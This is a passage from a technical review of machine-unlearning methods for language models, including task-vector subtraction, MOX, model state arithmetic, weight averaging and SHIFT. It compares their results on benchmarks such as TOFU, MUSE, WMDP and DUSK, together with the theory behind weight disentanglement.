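Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem that their training "converges without collapse". It assumes that the loss can't fall below zero and changes smoothly, that its slope stays steep wherever the loss is above its minimum, and that the training text is varied. Under these conditions, gradient descent reaches the minimum, where the model's predictions match the data. Because the data is varied, the model can't then collapse, which the paper defines as giving the same token everywhere.

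This is a result about the reinforced model. It does not show that the extrapolated model has forgotten anything, or even that it still works. Suppose a model had a single weight w and the loss on the forget set were (w − w*)², with the base model at a distance d from the best value w*. Training takes the reinforced model to w*. Extrapolation then goes the other way and ends at a distance (1 + α)d, where the loss is

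(1 + α)² d²

At α = 4 the loss is 25 times the base model's, and at α = 8 it is 81 times. It grows without limit, as it would under gradient ascent, so control still depends on the developer's choice of α. The example also illustrates the limitation Ilharco and colleagues found. If the base model already predicts the content perfectly, d is zero, and no value of α will change the model.

Huang and colleagues also compared the directions in which different methods moved the weights. The method of Zhang and colleagues, a tempered form of gradient ascent, moved them in almost exactly the opposite direction to the reinforced model, and so in much the same direction as MOX. This suggests that extrapolation and gradient ascent have more in common than MOX's name for the problem, "irreversible gradient", implies. MOX's advantage may therefore come more from how easily a developer can control how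 far the weights move than from the direction they move in.

### A test of relearning

Low scores after unlearning don't mean much if a little further training brings the knowledge back. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues test this on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, by unlearning it from Llama2-7B and then fine-tuning the model again to try to recover it. They don't explain the scale of the scores, but a higher score means the model has more of the knowledge. The original model scored 5.21.

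| | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.53 | 4.88 | 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.98 | 5.01 | 95% |
| MOX | 0.54 | 3.82 | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Huang and colleagues conclude that MOX is much more resistant to relearning. It ended with the lowest score, but it also began with the lowest, and it regained 3.28 points, almost as many as gradient ascent (3.35). Most of the lost knowledge came back with all three methods.

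The paper doesn't test whether the forgotten content can be extracted without retraining the model. It includes two sample continuations of Harry Potter passages, but in both, MOX's reply mostly repeats the prompt, so the samples reveal little about what the model retains.

### Subtracting from an earlier starting point

MOX and plain task vectors both train the reinforced model from a model that has already learned the content. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this is the main weakness of task vectors for unlearning. Their method, model state arithmetic, first appeared in 2025, and they revised it in 2026. It goes back to a checkpoint from before the model saw the content, trains that checkpoint on the forget set, and subtracts the resulting change from the current model:

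θ_unlearned = θ_current − α (θ_checkpoint+forget − θ_checkpoint)

If retain data is available, they also train the checkpoint on a sample of it and add a multiple β of that change.

Starting from the earlier checkpoint should give a clearer signal. A model that already knows the content changes little when trained on it again, and much of that change may be unrelated to the content. A checkpoint that has never seen the content has to learn it from scratch, so its weight change should be closer to the one the current model underwent when it first learned the content. In the simplest case, where the current model is the checkpoint fine-tuned on the forget set in the same way, the two changes are identical, and subtracting with α = 1 restores the checkpoint exactly.

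In practice, the current model has learned much else since the checkpoint, so developers can't simply go back to it. The method then relies on the content having about the same effect on the weights at both stages of training.

To test it on TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o each answer from the unlearned model and asked which of several candidates it most resembled: the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several false ones. They checked 200 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 96%. For forgotten authors, "forgotten" is the share of answers that did not match the true one, and "matches retrained" is the share that came closest to the retrained model's. "Retained" is the share of answers about other authors that matched either the true answer or the retrained model's. These are the results for the 10% set:

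| | OLMo-2-7B: forgotten | Matches retrained | Retained | Llama-3.1-8B: forgotten | Matches retrained | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Plain task vector | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Model state arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The OLMo row uses the last checkpoint before TOFU, and the Llama row uses the pretrained model before instruction tuning. With OLMo, the earlier start led to much more forgetting for the same loss of retained answers. With Llama, both methods produced about the same amount of forgetting, but the task vector damaged almost half of the retained answers. Rezaei and colleagues searched the same ranges of α and β for both methods on Llama, so the starting point is the most likely reason for the difference.

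Matching the retrained model less than half the time may be a better result than it seems. A model with no training data about a fictitious author has to make up its answers, and a second retrained model might well make up different ones. However, Rezaei and colleagues used this measure to choose α and β, so a developer with no retrained model could not tune the method this way.

The forget-quality scores are much less consistent. On Llama-3.1-8B, model state arithmetic scored 0.64 with the pretrained model and 0.04 with the instruction-tuned one, although the judge rated the two results almost equally. On Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 0.02 with the pretrained model and 0.28 with the instruction-tuned one, while the plain task vector scored 0.86. Rezaei and colleagues consider forget quality too sensitive for their main comparisons. The same doubt applies to MOX's small lead on this measure.

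The RESTOR benchmark trains a model on false statements about well-known people and other entities, then tests whether unlearning recovers the model's earlier knowledge. Training on the false statements lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.8% to 44.3%. Subtracting a plain task vector left it at 44.5%, while model state arithmetic brought it back to 64.0%.

However, this test is close to the simplest case described above. The current model is the instruction-tuned model plus training on the false statements, and the checkpoint is the instruction-tuned model itself. If both training runs use similar settings, the subtraction mostly restores a model the developers already had. Starting from the pretrained model is a fairer test, and it raised accuracy to 59.4%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. With OLMo-2-7B, starting from a checkpoint about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier still recovered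 two-thirds of the loss.

On the Harry Potter books, model state arithmetic again came close to the retrained model. For OLMo, verbatim memory fell from 0.49 to 0.16 and retained knowledge was 0.65; the retrained model scored 0.17 and 0.67. Privacy leakage was 14.7, outside the range Huang and colleagues aimed for but far better than the task vector's −84.3. For Llama-3.1-8B, privacy leakage was −1.4.

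These scores mainly concern the exact text of the books. Rezaei and colleagues left out questions about the books' content because the current and retrained models scored about the same on them. Both models had probably learned about Harry Potter in pretraining, so even the "clean" checkpoint contained some of this knowledge. Unlearning removed what fine-tuning had added, but the test could not show whether it would also have removed knowledge from pretraining.

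### How early must the checkpoint be?

In two experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, the subtraction reached a much higher forget quality when the checkpoint predated the content. In the first, the model trained on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. Forget quality was 0.70 using the instruction-tuned model from before TOFU and about 10⁻⁹ using the model from just after it. In the second, the model trained on TOFU, then web text, then TOFU again. Forget quality was 0.64 using a checkpoint from before the first round of TOFU and about 0.00002 using one from between the two rounds. The judge's scores differed less, but in the same direction.

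A checkpoint can also be too old. On TOFU, OLMo checkpoints from a few hundred billion tokens before the fine-tuning worked about as well as the last one. The earliest, trained on 500 billion of the model's roughly 4 trillion tokens, kept 64% of the retained answers, compared with 82% to 85% for the later ones.

Developers therefore need to know when the model was first trained on the content, and Rezaei and colleagues suggest that they keep an index of this during training. This is feasible for documents that appeared once, late in training, because developers routinely save checkpoints. Harry Potter is much harder, because text from and about the books is all over the web and a model is probably trained on some of it almost from the start of pretraining. The last checkpoint without it might be too early to be useful.

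## Is averaging with the base model enough when fine-tuning added the content?

If a model learned the unwanted content only in fine-tuning, its developers can move it partway back from λ = 1 toward the base model at λ = 0. They have to hope that the content fades sooner than what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

### Planted strings at the halfway point

Pandey measured this on Llama-3.2-1B, with 100 random 16-digit strings planted in the fine-tuning text. The training used LoRA, so blending with the base model means multiplying the small added matrices by λ. Pandey could extract 97% of the strings from the fine-tuned model (λ = 1) and none at λ = 0.5. Between those two settings, the loss on held-out text fell from 2.39 to 2.20.

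Blending also prevented leaks much better than stopping training early. At a held-out loss of about 2.25, the blended model leaked 7% of the strings and the early-stopped model leaked 71%.

But 2.20 is also the base model's loss. Fine-tuning had raised the loss on held-out text, and blending reversed the increase. By this measure, the developers could have gone back to the base model, which has none of the strings and predicts held-out text just as well. The result therefore doesn't show whether a halfway blend keeps the benefits of fine-tuning. Showing that would require a test on a task that fine-tuning had improved. Held-out loss is also a poor guide to privacy, since *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* reports that models in the same low-loss region can differ substantially on privacy measures.

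One clear advantage of planted strings over a novel is that a score of zero does not indicate over-forgetting. A model retrained without the strings could not guess 16 random digits, so it would also score zero.

Extraction is all or nothing. By the usual definition, which *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) also uses, a model has memorised a passage if, given the opening, it reproduces the rest exactly when always choosing the likeliest next token. Suppose that at each position in a 16-digit number, a blended model gave the right digit a probability of 40% and some wrong digit 45%. It would never produce the number this way. Yet it would give the whole number a probability of about 4 in 10 million, some four billion times better than chance, and an attacker with a shortlist of candidates could easily pick out the right one.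 For this reason, *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* measures sequence likelihood and practical extractability independently.

One small model trained with LoRA is also limited evidence for a general rule. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models memorise far less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Pandey's model had still clearly memorised its strings, but a fully fine-tuned model's weights might have to move closer to the base model's before it forgot them. Pandey presents the method as an empirical mitigation and claims no formal privacy guarantee.

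### Averaging with siblings or with the parent

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava had already found that averaging weights removes memorised text, but they averaged several fine-tuned models with each other. They fine-tuned GPT-2 three times for ten epochs, each time on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were the same in all three runs. The table gives a memorisation ratio, which is 1 when a model has memorised the articles to the same degree as the original GPT-2, and lower when it has memorised them more.

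| | Articles only model A saw | Articles all three saw | Perplexity on unseen articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |
| Model A | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.3 |
| Average of the three models | 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| One model trained on all the articles | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.5 |

The average lost much of what only one model had memorised and kept nearly all of what the three had in common. The arithmetic suggests why. All three models started from the same weights, so if τ_A, τ_B and τ_C are the changes that fine-tuning made, the average is

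θ_average = θ_GPT-2 + (τ_A + τ_B + τ_C) / 3

Averaging the three runs fully preserves a change that all of them made but shrinks a change that only one made to a third of its size.

The base model has none of the changes made by fine-tuning, so averaging with it shrinks all of them by the same factor, wanted or not. Averaging sibling models, which are fine-tuned from the same base, preserves the wanted skills better. When Zaman and colleagues trained for five epochs instead of ten, each model alone had a perplexity of 25.0 on unseen articles, which was worse than GPT-2. The averaged model had a perplexity of 23.1, slightly better than GPT-2.

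The forgetting was less complete than the score of 0.66 suggests. Ten epochs of training had raised the averaged model's perplexity on unseen news to about 1.3 times GPT-2's, so an article it had never seen should score about 1.3, not 1. The articles that only one run had seen score half that. Zaman and colleagues confirm that their averaged models still remember the training articles better than held-out text, so an outsider could probably tell which articles the developers had used.

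One proposal is for developers to split a dataset into parts, train a model on each and average the models, so that personal details found in only one part fade. Developers would have to plan this before training starts, and it wouldn't remove a phone number that appears in every part. The experiments also cover only GPT-2 and BERT, an older model used mostly to classify text.

A later paper, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, reports a similar effect in vision and language models, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. It found that in the late steps of fine-tuning, models mostly memorise a few difficult examples, which merging then loses. Random digits are about as difficult as examples can be, which may be why Pandey's strings disappeared by the halfway point. Facts and prose might last longer because they are easier to learn.

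Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, also merged two models that had already been through unlearning, one that had forgotten too much and one that had forgotten too little. They came second of 26 teams in a competition, although the merged model answered a question about where the Eiffel Tower is with a string of sixes.

### Relearning what the average removed

Luong and Chen's method, SHIFT, starts with the average and then corrects it. In an example with only two weights, the base model is at (0, 0) and the fine-tuned model is at (3, 2). The 3 comes from training on the retain set, and the 2 comes only from training on the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set would be at (3, 0).

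No blend can reach that point, because every blend keeps the two numbers in the ratio 3 to 2. The closest blend, at λ ≈ 0.69, is about (2.1, 1.4), which loses the same share of the wanted and unwanted parts.

SHIFT takes the plain average, (1.5, 1), and trains it briefly on the retain set. This brings the first number back to 3 and should leave the second unchanged. The result, (3, 1), which Luong and Chen call the lookahead, differs from the fine-tuned model, (3, 2), only in the unwanted part and is halfway to the retrained model, (3, 0). Doubling the step from (3, 2) to (3, 1) therefore reaches (3, 0).

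Their first proposition extends this to any number of weights. Let τ be the whole change that fine-tuning made, and Pτ the part of it that lies in directions affecting the model's predictions on the retain set. If the developers shrink τ by a fraction ρ and then relearn the retain set, the result is

θ_retrained = θ_base + Pτ

θ_lookahead = θ_fine-tuned + ρ (θ_retrained − θ_fine-tuned)

The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent can only move weights in directions that change the predictions it is training on. Shrinking removes ρτ and relearning restores ρPτ, so the model still lacks ρ(τ − Pτ), a fixed share of what cannot be learned from the retain set. Relearning restores anything that can be learned from both the forget and retain sets, as it should, because a retrained model would have learned it too.

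The proposition assumes that logits change in exact proportion to weights, that the original training fitted its data perfectly, and that relearning continues until the model fits the retain set again.

Under these assumptions, the method also has a stopping point, the retrained model at (3, 0). From there, averaging gives (1.5, 0) and relearning returns to (3, 0), so repeating the method changes nothing. Gradient ascent and extrapolation away from a reinforced model have no such point. In this method, ρ determines the size of the extrapolation.

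Repeating the procedure also corrects for a step of the wrong size. If each round moves s times the estimated distance, the unwanted part after n rounds is (1 − s)^n times its original value. With s = 1.5, it would go from 2 to −1, then to 0.5 and −0.25. It converges to zero for any s between 0 and 2.

Unlike model state arithmetic, SHIFT never trains a model to fit the forget set better. *Unmerge* also isolates the part of the fine-tuning change that is specific to the forget set, but estimates it from the inputs each layer receives on the two sets.

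### How far real models depart from the theory

Luong and Chen checked the lookahead on TOFU's 10% set with Llama-3.2-1B before building the rest of the method on it. The fine-tuned model's log-probability for the correct tokens about forgotten authors was 2.45 nats (natural-log units) per token higher than the retrained model's, so the probability was typically about 12 times as high. The lookahead, with its step doubled, accounted for a drop of 1.9 nats, or nearly 80% of the gap.

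That figure includes a correction based on authors the model was never trained on. Without that correction, the average drop was about 1.5 nats, closer to 60% of the gap.

The correction was necessary because the lookahead also changed predictions it should have left alone. On the never-seen authors, it raised the log-probability of the correct tokens by up to 0.96 nats, more than doubling their probability. Luong and Chen attribute this drift to the shrinking, which reduces an overconfident model's confidence in general. Relearning for 64 steps instead of 16 did not remove the drift.

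They therefore never use the lookahead as the finished model. They run it on the forget set next to the current model and extrapolate the difference in predictions:

v_target = v_current + (s/ρ) (v_lookahead − v_current)

The current model then trains to match this target on the forget set only, while a second loss term keeps its predictions on the retain set close to those of the original fine-tuned model. The next round computes a new lookahead from the updated model. The standard recipe has four rounds with ρ = ½. The first round uses s = ½, which puts the target at the lookahead rather than beyond it, because the first change is the largest and the least reliable to extrapolate. The later rounds use s = 1.

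This method also extrapolates in logits, but it moves past a model that knows less, whereas Eldan and Russinovich moved away from a model that knew more. Their ReLU only lowers logits. Luong and Chen's target can also raise them, which made a large difference in these results for TOFU's 5% set. Distance is the average gap to the retrained model on four measures of forgetting, and utility measures what the model can still do.

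| | Distance to retrained model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 0.016 | 0.705 |
| Without raised tokens | 0.060 | 0.703 |
| Without relearning | 0.015 | 0.698 |
| Lookahead kept as the model, one round | 0.084 | 0.668 |
| Lookahead kept as the model, four rounds | 0.013 | 0.573 |

The last two rows are the closest test of whether averaging is enough, because they keep the averaged weights. After one round of averaging and relearning, the model had forgotten too little. Four rounds brought forgetting almost exactly to the retrained model's level but reduced utility by nearly a fifth. Averaging evidently doesn't remove facts about authors as cleanly as it removed Pandey's digits, even with some relearning to protect the rest.

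The third row doesn't fit the theory well. Without relearning, the lookahead is a plain average with the base model, and doubling the step from (3, 2) to (1.5, 1) lands on (0, 0). In the linear case, the target is then the base model's prediction. This version did about as well as the full method, which suggests that much of SHIFT's success comes from applying the change only to the forget set and holding the retain set in place. Relearning did help at twice the learning rate, where leaving it out nearly doubled the distance, from 0.006 to 0.011.

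### Results on the benchmarks

Luong and Chen tested SHIFT on three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and on all three of TOFU's forget sets. Its average distance from the retrained model was 0.019. The next closest was the bounded method of Zhang and colleagues, at 0.071, while gradient ascent averaged 0.202. On a combined score for forgetting and utility, SHIFT averaged 0.633, almost the same as the retrained models' 0.637.

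Results on TOFU's own test are less favorable. SHIFT had the best average forget quality of the twelve methods, but that average, taken over logarithms of p-values, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009, so in a typical setting the test could still distinguish the model from the retrained one.

The comparison also used default settings for every other method, whereas Luong and Chen had chosen SHIFT's training budget on one of the nine combinations of model and forget set. The defaults matter because the older methods are very sensitive to the learning rate. The table adds SHIFT to the earlier comparison of privacy leakage across learning rates, on the 5% set with the 1B model.

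| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | −100 | −70 | +8 | +37 | +52 |
| SHIFT | −97 | −74 | −23 | +6 | +6 |

At 0.00002, the older method is closer to zero, but a developer without a retrained model wouldn't know to choose that value. SHIFT's main advantage here is that training harder doesn't make it forget too much, although it still forgets too little if the training is too weak. When Luong and Chen doubled the number of rounds, SHIFT's distance from the retrained model stayed below 0.02, while Zhang and colleagues' method went past the target and settled at a leakage of +24. SHIFT takes only slightly longer to train, at 19 minutes on one GPU compared with 15 for the older method.

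MUSE's news articles were harder for SHIFT. On a scale from 0 to 1, verbatim memory fell from 0.579 to 0.235, close to the retrained model's 0.202, and retained knowledge barely dropped, from 0.555 to 0.539. But factual memory only fell from 0.644 to 0.572, well above the retrained model's 0.328. SHIFT removed about nine-tenths of the excess recitation but less than a quarter of the excess factual knowledge. Luong and Chen stress the retained knowledge, which was the highest of any method they tested. But this result is close to a failure for someone who wants the model to lose the information in the articles.

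They also tried to bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning the unlearned 1B model on half of the forgotten TOFU authors and testing it on the other half. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete an answer from a shorter opening. SHIFT's score rose from 0.056 to 0.065, and the retrained model's rose about as much, from 0.060 to 0.070. RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set, looked better before the attack, at 0.029, but rose to 0.195 after it. SHIFT stayed closest to the retrained model at all six attack strengths.

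The held-out side of the test has only five authors. The attack also destroys knowledge, lowering the extraction strength of the original model, which had never unlearned anything, from 0.684 to 0.316. At the strongest setting, Zhang and colleagues' method was almost as close to the retrained model as SHIFT was (0.010 against 0.008), probably because the extra training had by then removed much of the difference between the models.

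SHIFT needs the weights from before the fine-tuning, and Luong and Chen acknowledge that it doesn't apply to content from pretraining. It also needs the retain set. A developer who has both could fine-tune the base model again without the forget set and get the retrained model itself. SHIFT takes less computation than this retraining, since each lookahead trains on only 512 of the 3,800 retained question-and-answer pairs in the 5% setting. The difference matters when the fine-tuning took a lot of computation or when deletion requests are frequent, and much less when the whole fine-tuning run takes an afternoon.

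## When does the difference between the two models isolate the unwanted content?

Every method that subtracts a reinforced model depends on the assumption that further training on the content moves the model in the direction it moved when it first learned that content, and in few others.

The difference can fail to isolate the unwanted content in two ways. It may miss some of that content, as it did when Llama2 already predicted a name with near certainty or when reinforcement switched the model's prediction from Ron to Hermione. Or it may include things the developers want to keep, such as ordinary English or facts that other documents also contain. Subtraction then weakens those as well, and a larger α weakens them more.

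### When weights and logits give the same answer

For small changes, it makes little difference whether developers subtract weights or logits. Write Δ for θ_reinforced − θ_base, and suppose that near the base model the logits change in proportion to the weights. For any text x and any multiple t of the difference,

v(x; θ_base + tΔ) = v_base(x) + t J(x)Δ

where J(x) lists how fast each logit changes with each weight. Setting t = 1 gives the reinforced model, so J(x)Δ must equal v_reinforced(x) − v_base(x). Setting t = −α gives the model with the weights subtracted:

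v(x; θ_base − αΔ) = v_base(x) − α (v_reinforced(x) − v_base(x))

The right-hand side is the formula for subtracting logits, so the two methods make identical predictions on every text.

Curvature breaks this equivalence, and its effect grows quickly with α. Suppose reinforcement raises the logit of "Ron" by 1, of which 0.95 is proportional to t and 0.05 to t². At α = 4, subtracting logits lowers "Ron" by 4, but subtracting weights lowers it by only 3, because the squared term has grown to 0.8 and still raises the logit. At α = 8, the reductions are 8 and 4.4. If the curvature had the opposite sign, subtracting weights would overshoot by as much as it falls short here. Curvature too small to notice in the reinforced model can therefore have a large effect when the weights are moved in the opposite direction from the base model.

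The equivalence does not hold for the ReLU formula at any α, because the formula leaves out the logits that fell. It also does not hold after distillation unless the trained model matches its target exactly, and RKLD's trained model did not.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested whether real fine-tuning stays within the linear range. It replaced each fine-tuned version of CLIP, the image model from the original task-vector experiments, with a linear approximation that used the same change in weights. The approximations were much less accurate on the tasks, so fine-tuning had left the linear range.

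Even so, the approximations were better at forgetting. For one of the smaller CLIP models, average accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten started at 48.4%. Subtracting task vectors lowered it to 24.0% in the ordinary model and 14.8% in the linear approximation, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, accuracy on those tasks fell to 10.9% after subtraction, so linearity evidently helps subtraction but isn't necessary for it to work.

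### A model with two features

An invented example with two features shows what the subtraction removes. Suppose the base model has a strength of 2.0 on the unwanted content and 3.0 on the language ability that this content shares with other text. Reinforcement adds 0.8 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The last two columns show the result if a penalty on the retain set had cut the increase in language ability from 0.4 to 0.05.

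| | Content | Shared ability | Content, with penalty | Shared ability, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Reinforced model | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| Subtraction, α = 2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Subtraction, α = 4 | −1.2 | 1.4 | −1.2 | 2.8 |

At α = 2, the model loses 80% of the content and 27% of the shared ability. With the penalty, it still loses 80% of the content but only about 3% of the shared ability.

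At α = 4, the content strength is negative, so the model has over-forgotten. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the side effects.

Removing the content completely takes α = 2.5 and, without the penalty, also removes a third of the shared ability. A shorter training run that halved both changes would require α = 5 and do the same damage. The damage therefore depends on the ratio of the two changes, not on their size.

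This ratio is likely to be worst for content the model has learned best. If reinforcement added only 0.1 to the content but still added 0.4 to the shared ability, removing the content would require α = 20, which would subtract 8 from a shared ability of 3.

Developers can also remove the shared part from the difference before subtracting it. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes one such method, UNLEARN. It finds the weight directions that a task uses, then keeps only what related tasks don't use. It does this with a version of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, a standard procedure for making one set of directions perpendicular to another. In the example, this would turn the change (0.8, 0.4) into (0.8, 0). The developers still have to choose which related tasks to protect, as they do with the retain set for the penalty. SHIFT's proposition divides a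 weight change in a similar way.

### Do different subjects have their own directions?

Real models have billions of weights and no labelled features, so it isn't obvious that any direction affects just one subject. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the ideal case weight disentanglement. For two tasks with task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, it requires that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for any input x from task 1

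and the same with the roles reversed for task 2. On inputs from neither task, the edited model must behave exactly like the starting model, θ₀. The outputs may curve as much as they like along each task vector, provided that the curve affects only that task's inputs. This is why subtraction can work outside the linear range.

To measure how closely CLIP met this condition, they counted how many predictions on one task changed when they added the other task's vector. Few changed near the starting weights, but many did once both multiples exceeded 1. They say this is why the best multiple is usually below 1. MOX went up to α = 8, although its vectors may not be comparable in length.

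The separation seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP architecture from random weights, it averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks. A model built by adding the resulting task vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained one. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) objects that disentanglement describes success without explaining its cause. The paper proves that a further condition is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors perpendicular. Perpendicularity can be measured and encouraged in training, and encouraging it improved several task-arithmetic methods.

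The definition is hard to apply to a novel because it requires that no input belong to two tasks. Photographs of cars and photographs of handwritten digits don't overlap, but much of the text in a Harry Potter book could appear in other books. If the forget set and the retain set contain the same sentence, any edit that changes the model's predictions on it in one set also changes them in the other.

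*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that separation matters in language models. It compares six 254-million-parameter models, trained on English Wikipedia so that biology was separated from other subjects to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the least separated model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated one under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third. None of the three methods subtracts a reinforced model, but the comparison varies the model itself, which earlier work had held fixed.

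### What has been proved about transformers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove when subtraction works in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Theirs has one layer and one attention head, and it sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has a characteristic pattern, and the label depends on whether more of the input's tokens carry that pattern or its opposite. The correlation r between two tasks' patterns runs from −1 to 1. The model under study is

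θ₀ + τ_keep + λ τ_forget

so here λ is the multiple of the forget task's vector. Their second theorem guarantees a low error on the task to keep and a high error on the one to forget in three cases:

- Unrelated tasks (r = 0): λ is zero or negative.
- Contradictory tasks (r < 0): λ is negative, down to a limit on the order of −1/r².
- Aligned tasks (r > 0, but not close to 1): λ is between zero and a small *positive* number.

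In all three cases, the error bound for the retained task rises with the size of λ, so the guarantee no longer holds when the subtraction is very large.

In the third case, where the two tasks have something in common, the theorem guarantees forgetting only if the developers leave the vector out or add a small amount of it, not if they subtract it.

Even for unrelated tasks, λ = 0 describes a model that never learned the forget task. To read the theorem as a result about unlearning, one can start from λ = 1, where the model has learned both tasks, and subtract α times the same vector. This gives λ = 1 − α, so the guarantee begins at α = 1. But the guarantee applies only if developers subtract the same weight change that first taught the model the task. The change that produces a reinforced model is different, because it is made after the model has already learned the content. The proof doesn't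 cover this case, since all training in it starts from weights close to zero. Model state arithmetic, which trains from an earlier checkpoint, is a closer match.

Li and colleagues illustrate the three cases with an image classifier that tells odd digits from even ones, where the digits' colours can hint at the answer. When the hints in the two tasks were unrelated, the best subtraction reduced accuracy on the forget task to 50.3%, about the same as guessing, and left accuracy on the other task at 95.0%. When the colours gave the same hint in both tasks, subtracting nothing worked best, and the model still scored 90.5% on the task it was meant to forget.

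They also tried the method on Phi-1.5, a real language model, which they fine-tuned on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a task vector made from the first Harry Potter book alone, at the largest strength they tested. The table shows how much this reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the true text, for both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

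| | Full task vector | LoRA task vector |
|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter book | −37% | −36% |
| Second Harry Potter book | −35% | −24% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | −15% | −14% |

With the full vector, scores on the sequel fell almost as much as scores on the book to be forgotten. That would suit a developer who wants to remove the whole series, but not one who has to remove a single volume. The LoRA vector lowered the sequel's scores somewhat less. The scores were low from the start, at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there was no retrained model for comparison, so some of the drop may be a general decline in the model's writing.

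### Facts that both sets contain

A model may have to forget a news article but keep its knowledge of the event, because other sources describe the event too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK for this problem. Its five documents, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a list, describe 120 fictitious professors. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear in no other. The task is to make the model forget one document's wording and the 12 professors found only there, while keeping its knowledge of the 60 shared professors.

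They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents and tested nine unlearning methods, including a plain task vector with α = 1. The first three columns show scores for the model's answers to questions about the professors, and the last shows an average over six general benchmarks.

| | Only in the forgotten document | In every document | Only in the other documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
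| Original model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' bounded method | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |

The task vector removed about 62% of what it should have, but it also removed more than a third of the shared facts. The retrained model lost almost none of those facts. General ability didn't change, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have missed the loss of shared facts.

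Unlearning damaged knowledge of the shared facts more than knowledge of those found only in the other documents. This is to be expected because half of the profiles in the forgotten document describe shared professors, so the reinforced model trains directly on facts that it should leave alone. Its training text doesn't indicate which facts are shared.

Part of the damage comes from the test's design. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method at the first epoch where its score on the other documents' own facts fell below 70, so a milder subtraction would have kept more but also forgotten less. They did not test MOX, whose penalty might protect the shared facts if the retain set states them in different words.

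DUSK's other measures give conflicting results on whether the task vector caused too much or too little forgetting. The unlearned model's overlap with the forgotten document's wording was 0.33, close to the retrained model's 0.35. Its answers about the 12 professors showed too little forgetting, but its privacy leakage was +194, the highest of the nine methods, which is a sign of far too much. MOX's scores on MUSE's news articles conflicted in a similar way.

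### Facts that lead back to the forgotten one

A difference that isolates the forget set is sometimes too narrow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, give the example of a model that is supposed to forget that a patient, John, has diabetes. If the model retains the facts that John needs regular insulin and that insulin treats diabetes, it can still infer his diagnosis.

To test this, they had GPT-4o invent 12 people with ten private attributes each and write two question-answer pairs for each attribute. One pair states the fact to be forgotten, and the other states a related fact that implies it. They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat in different ways and applied gradient ascent. Gradient ascent removed the target facts less thoroughly when the model had also been trained on the related facts, and more thoroughly when it was applied to both.

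Wang and colleagues conclude that the model reconstructs the forgotten facts by reasoning. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Training on both sets gives the model twice as many examples about the same people, which could strengthen its memory of them without any reasoning. Unlearning both sets likewise uses twice as many examples.

They also found that unlearning only the target facts weakened the related ones for several epochs, until the effect levelled off. Their explanation is geometric. If learning two facts changes the weights in similar directions, a step that removes one also moves the model some way towards losing the other. For a step of length |v|, the movement along the second fact's direction is

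|v| × cos(angle between the two directions)

so a related fact whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the first receives half the push. Their method, UIPE, increases that push by extending the step that gradient ascent has already made:

θ = θ_base + (1 + α) (θ_ascent − θ_base)

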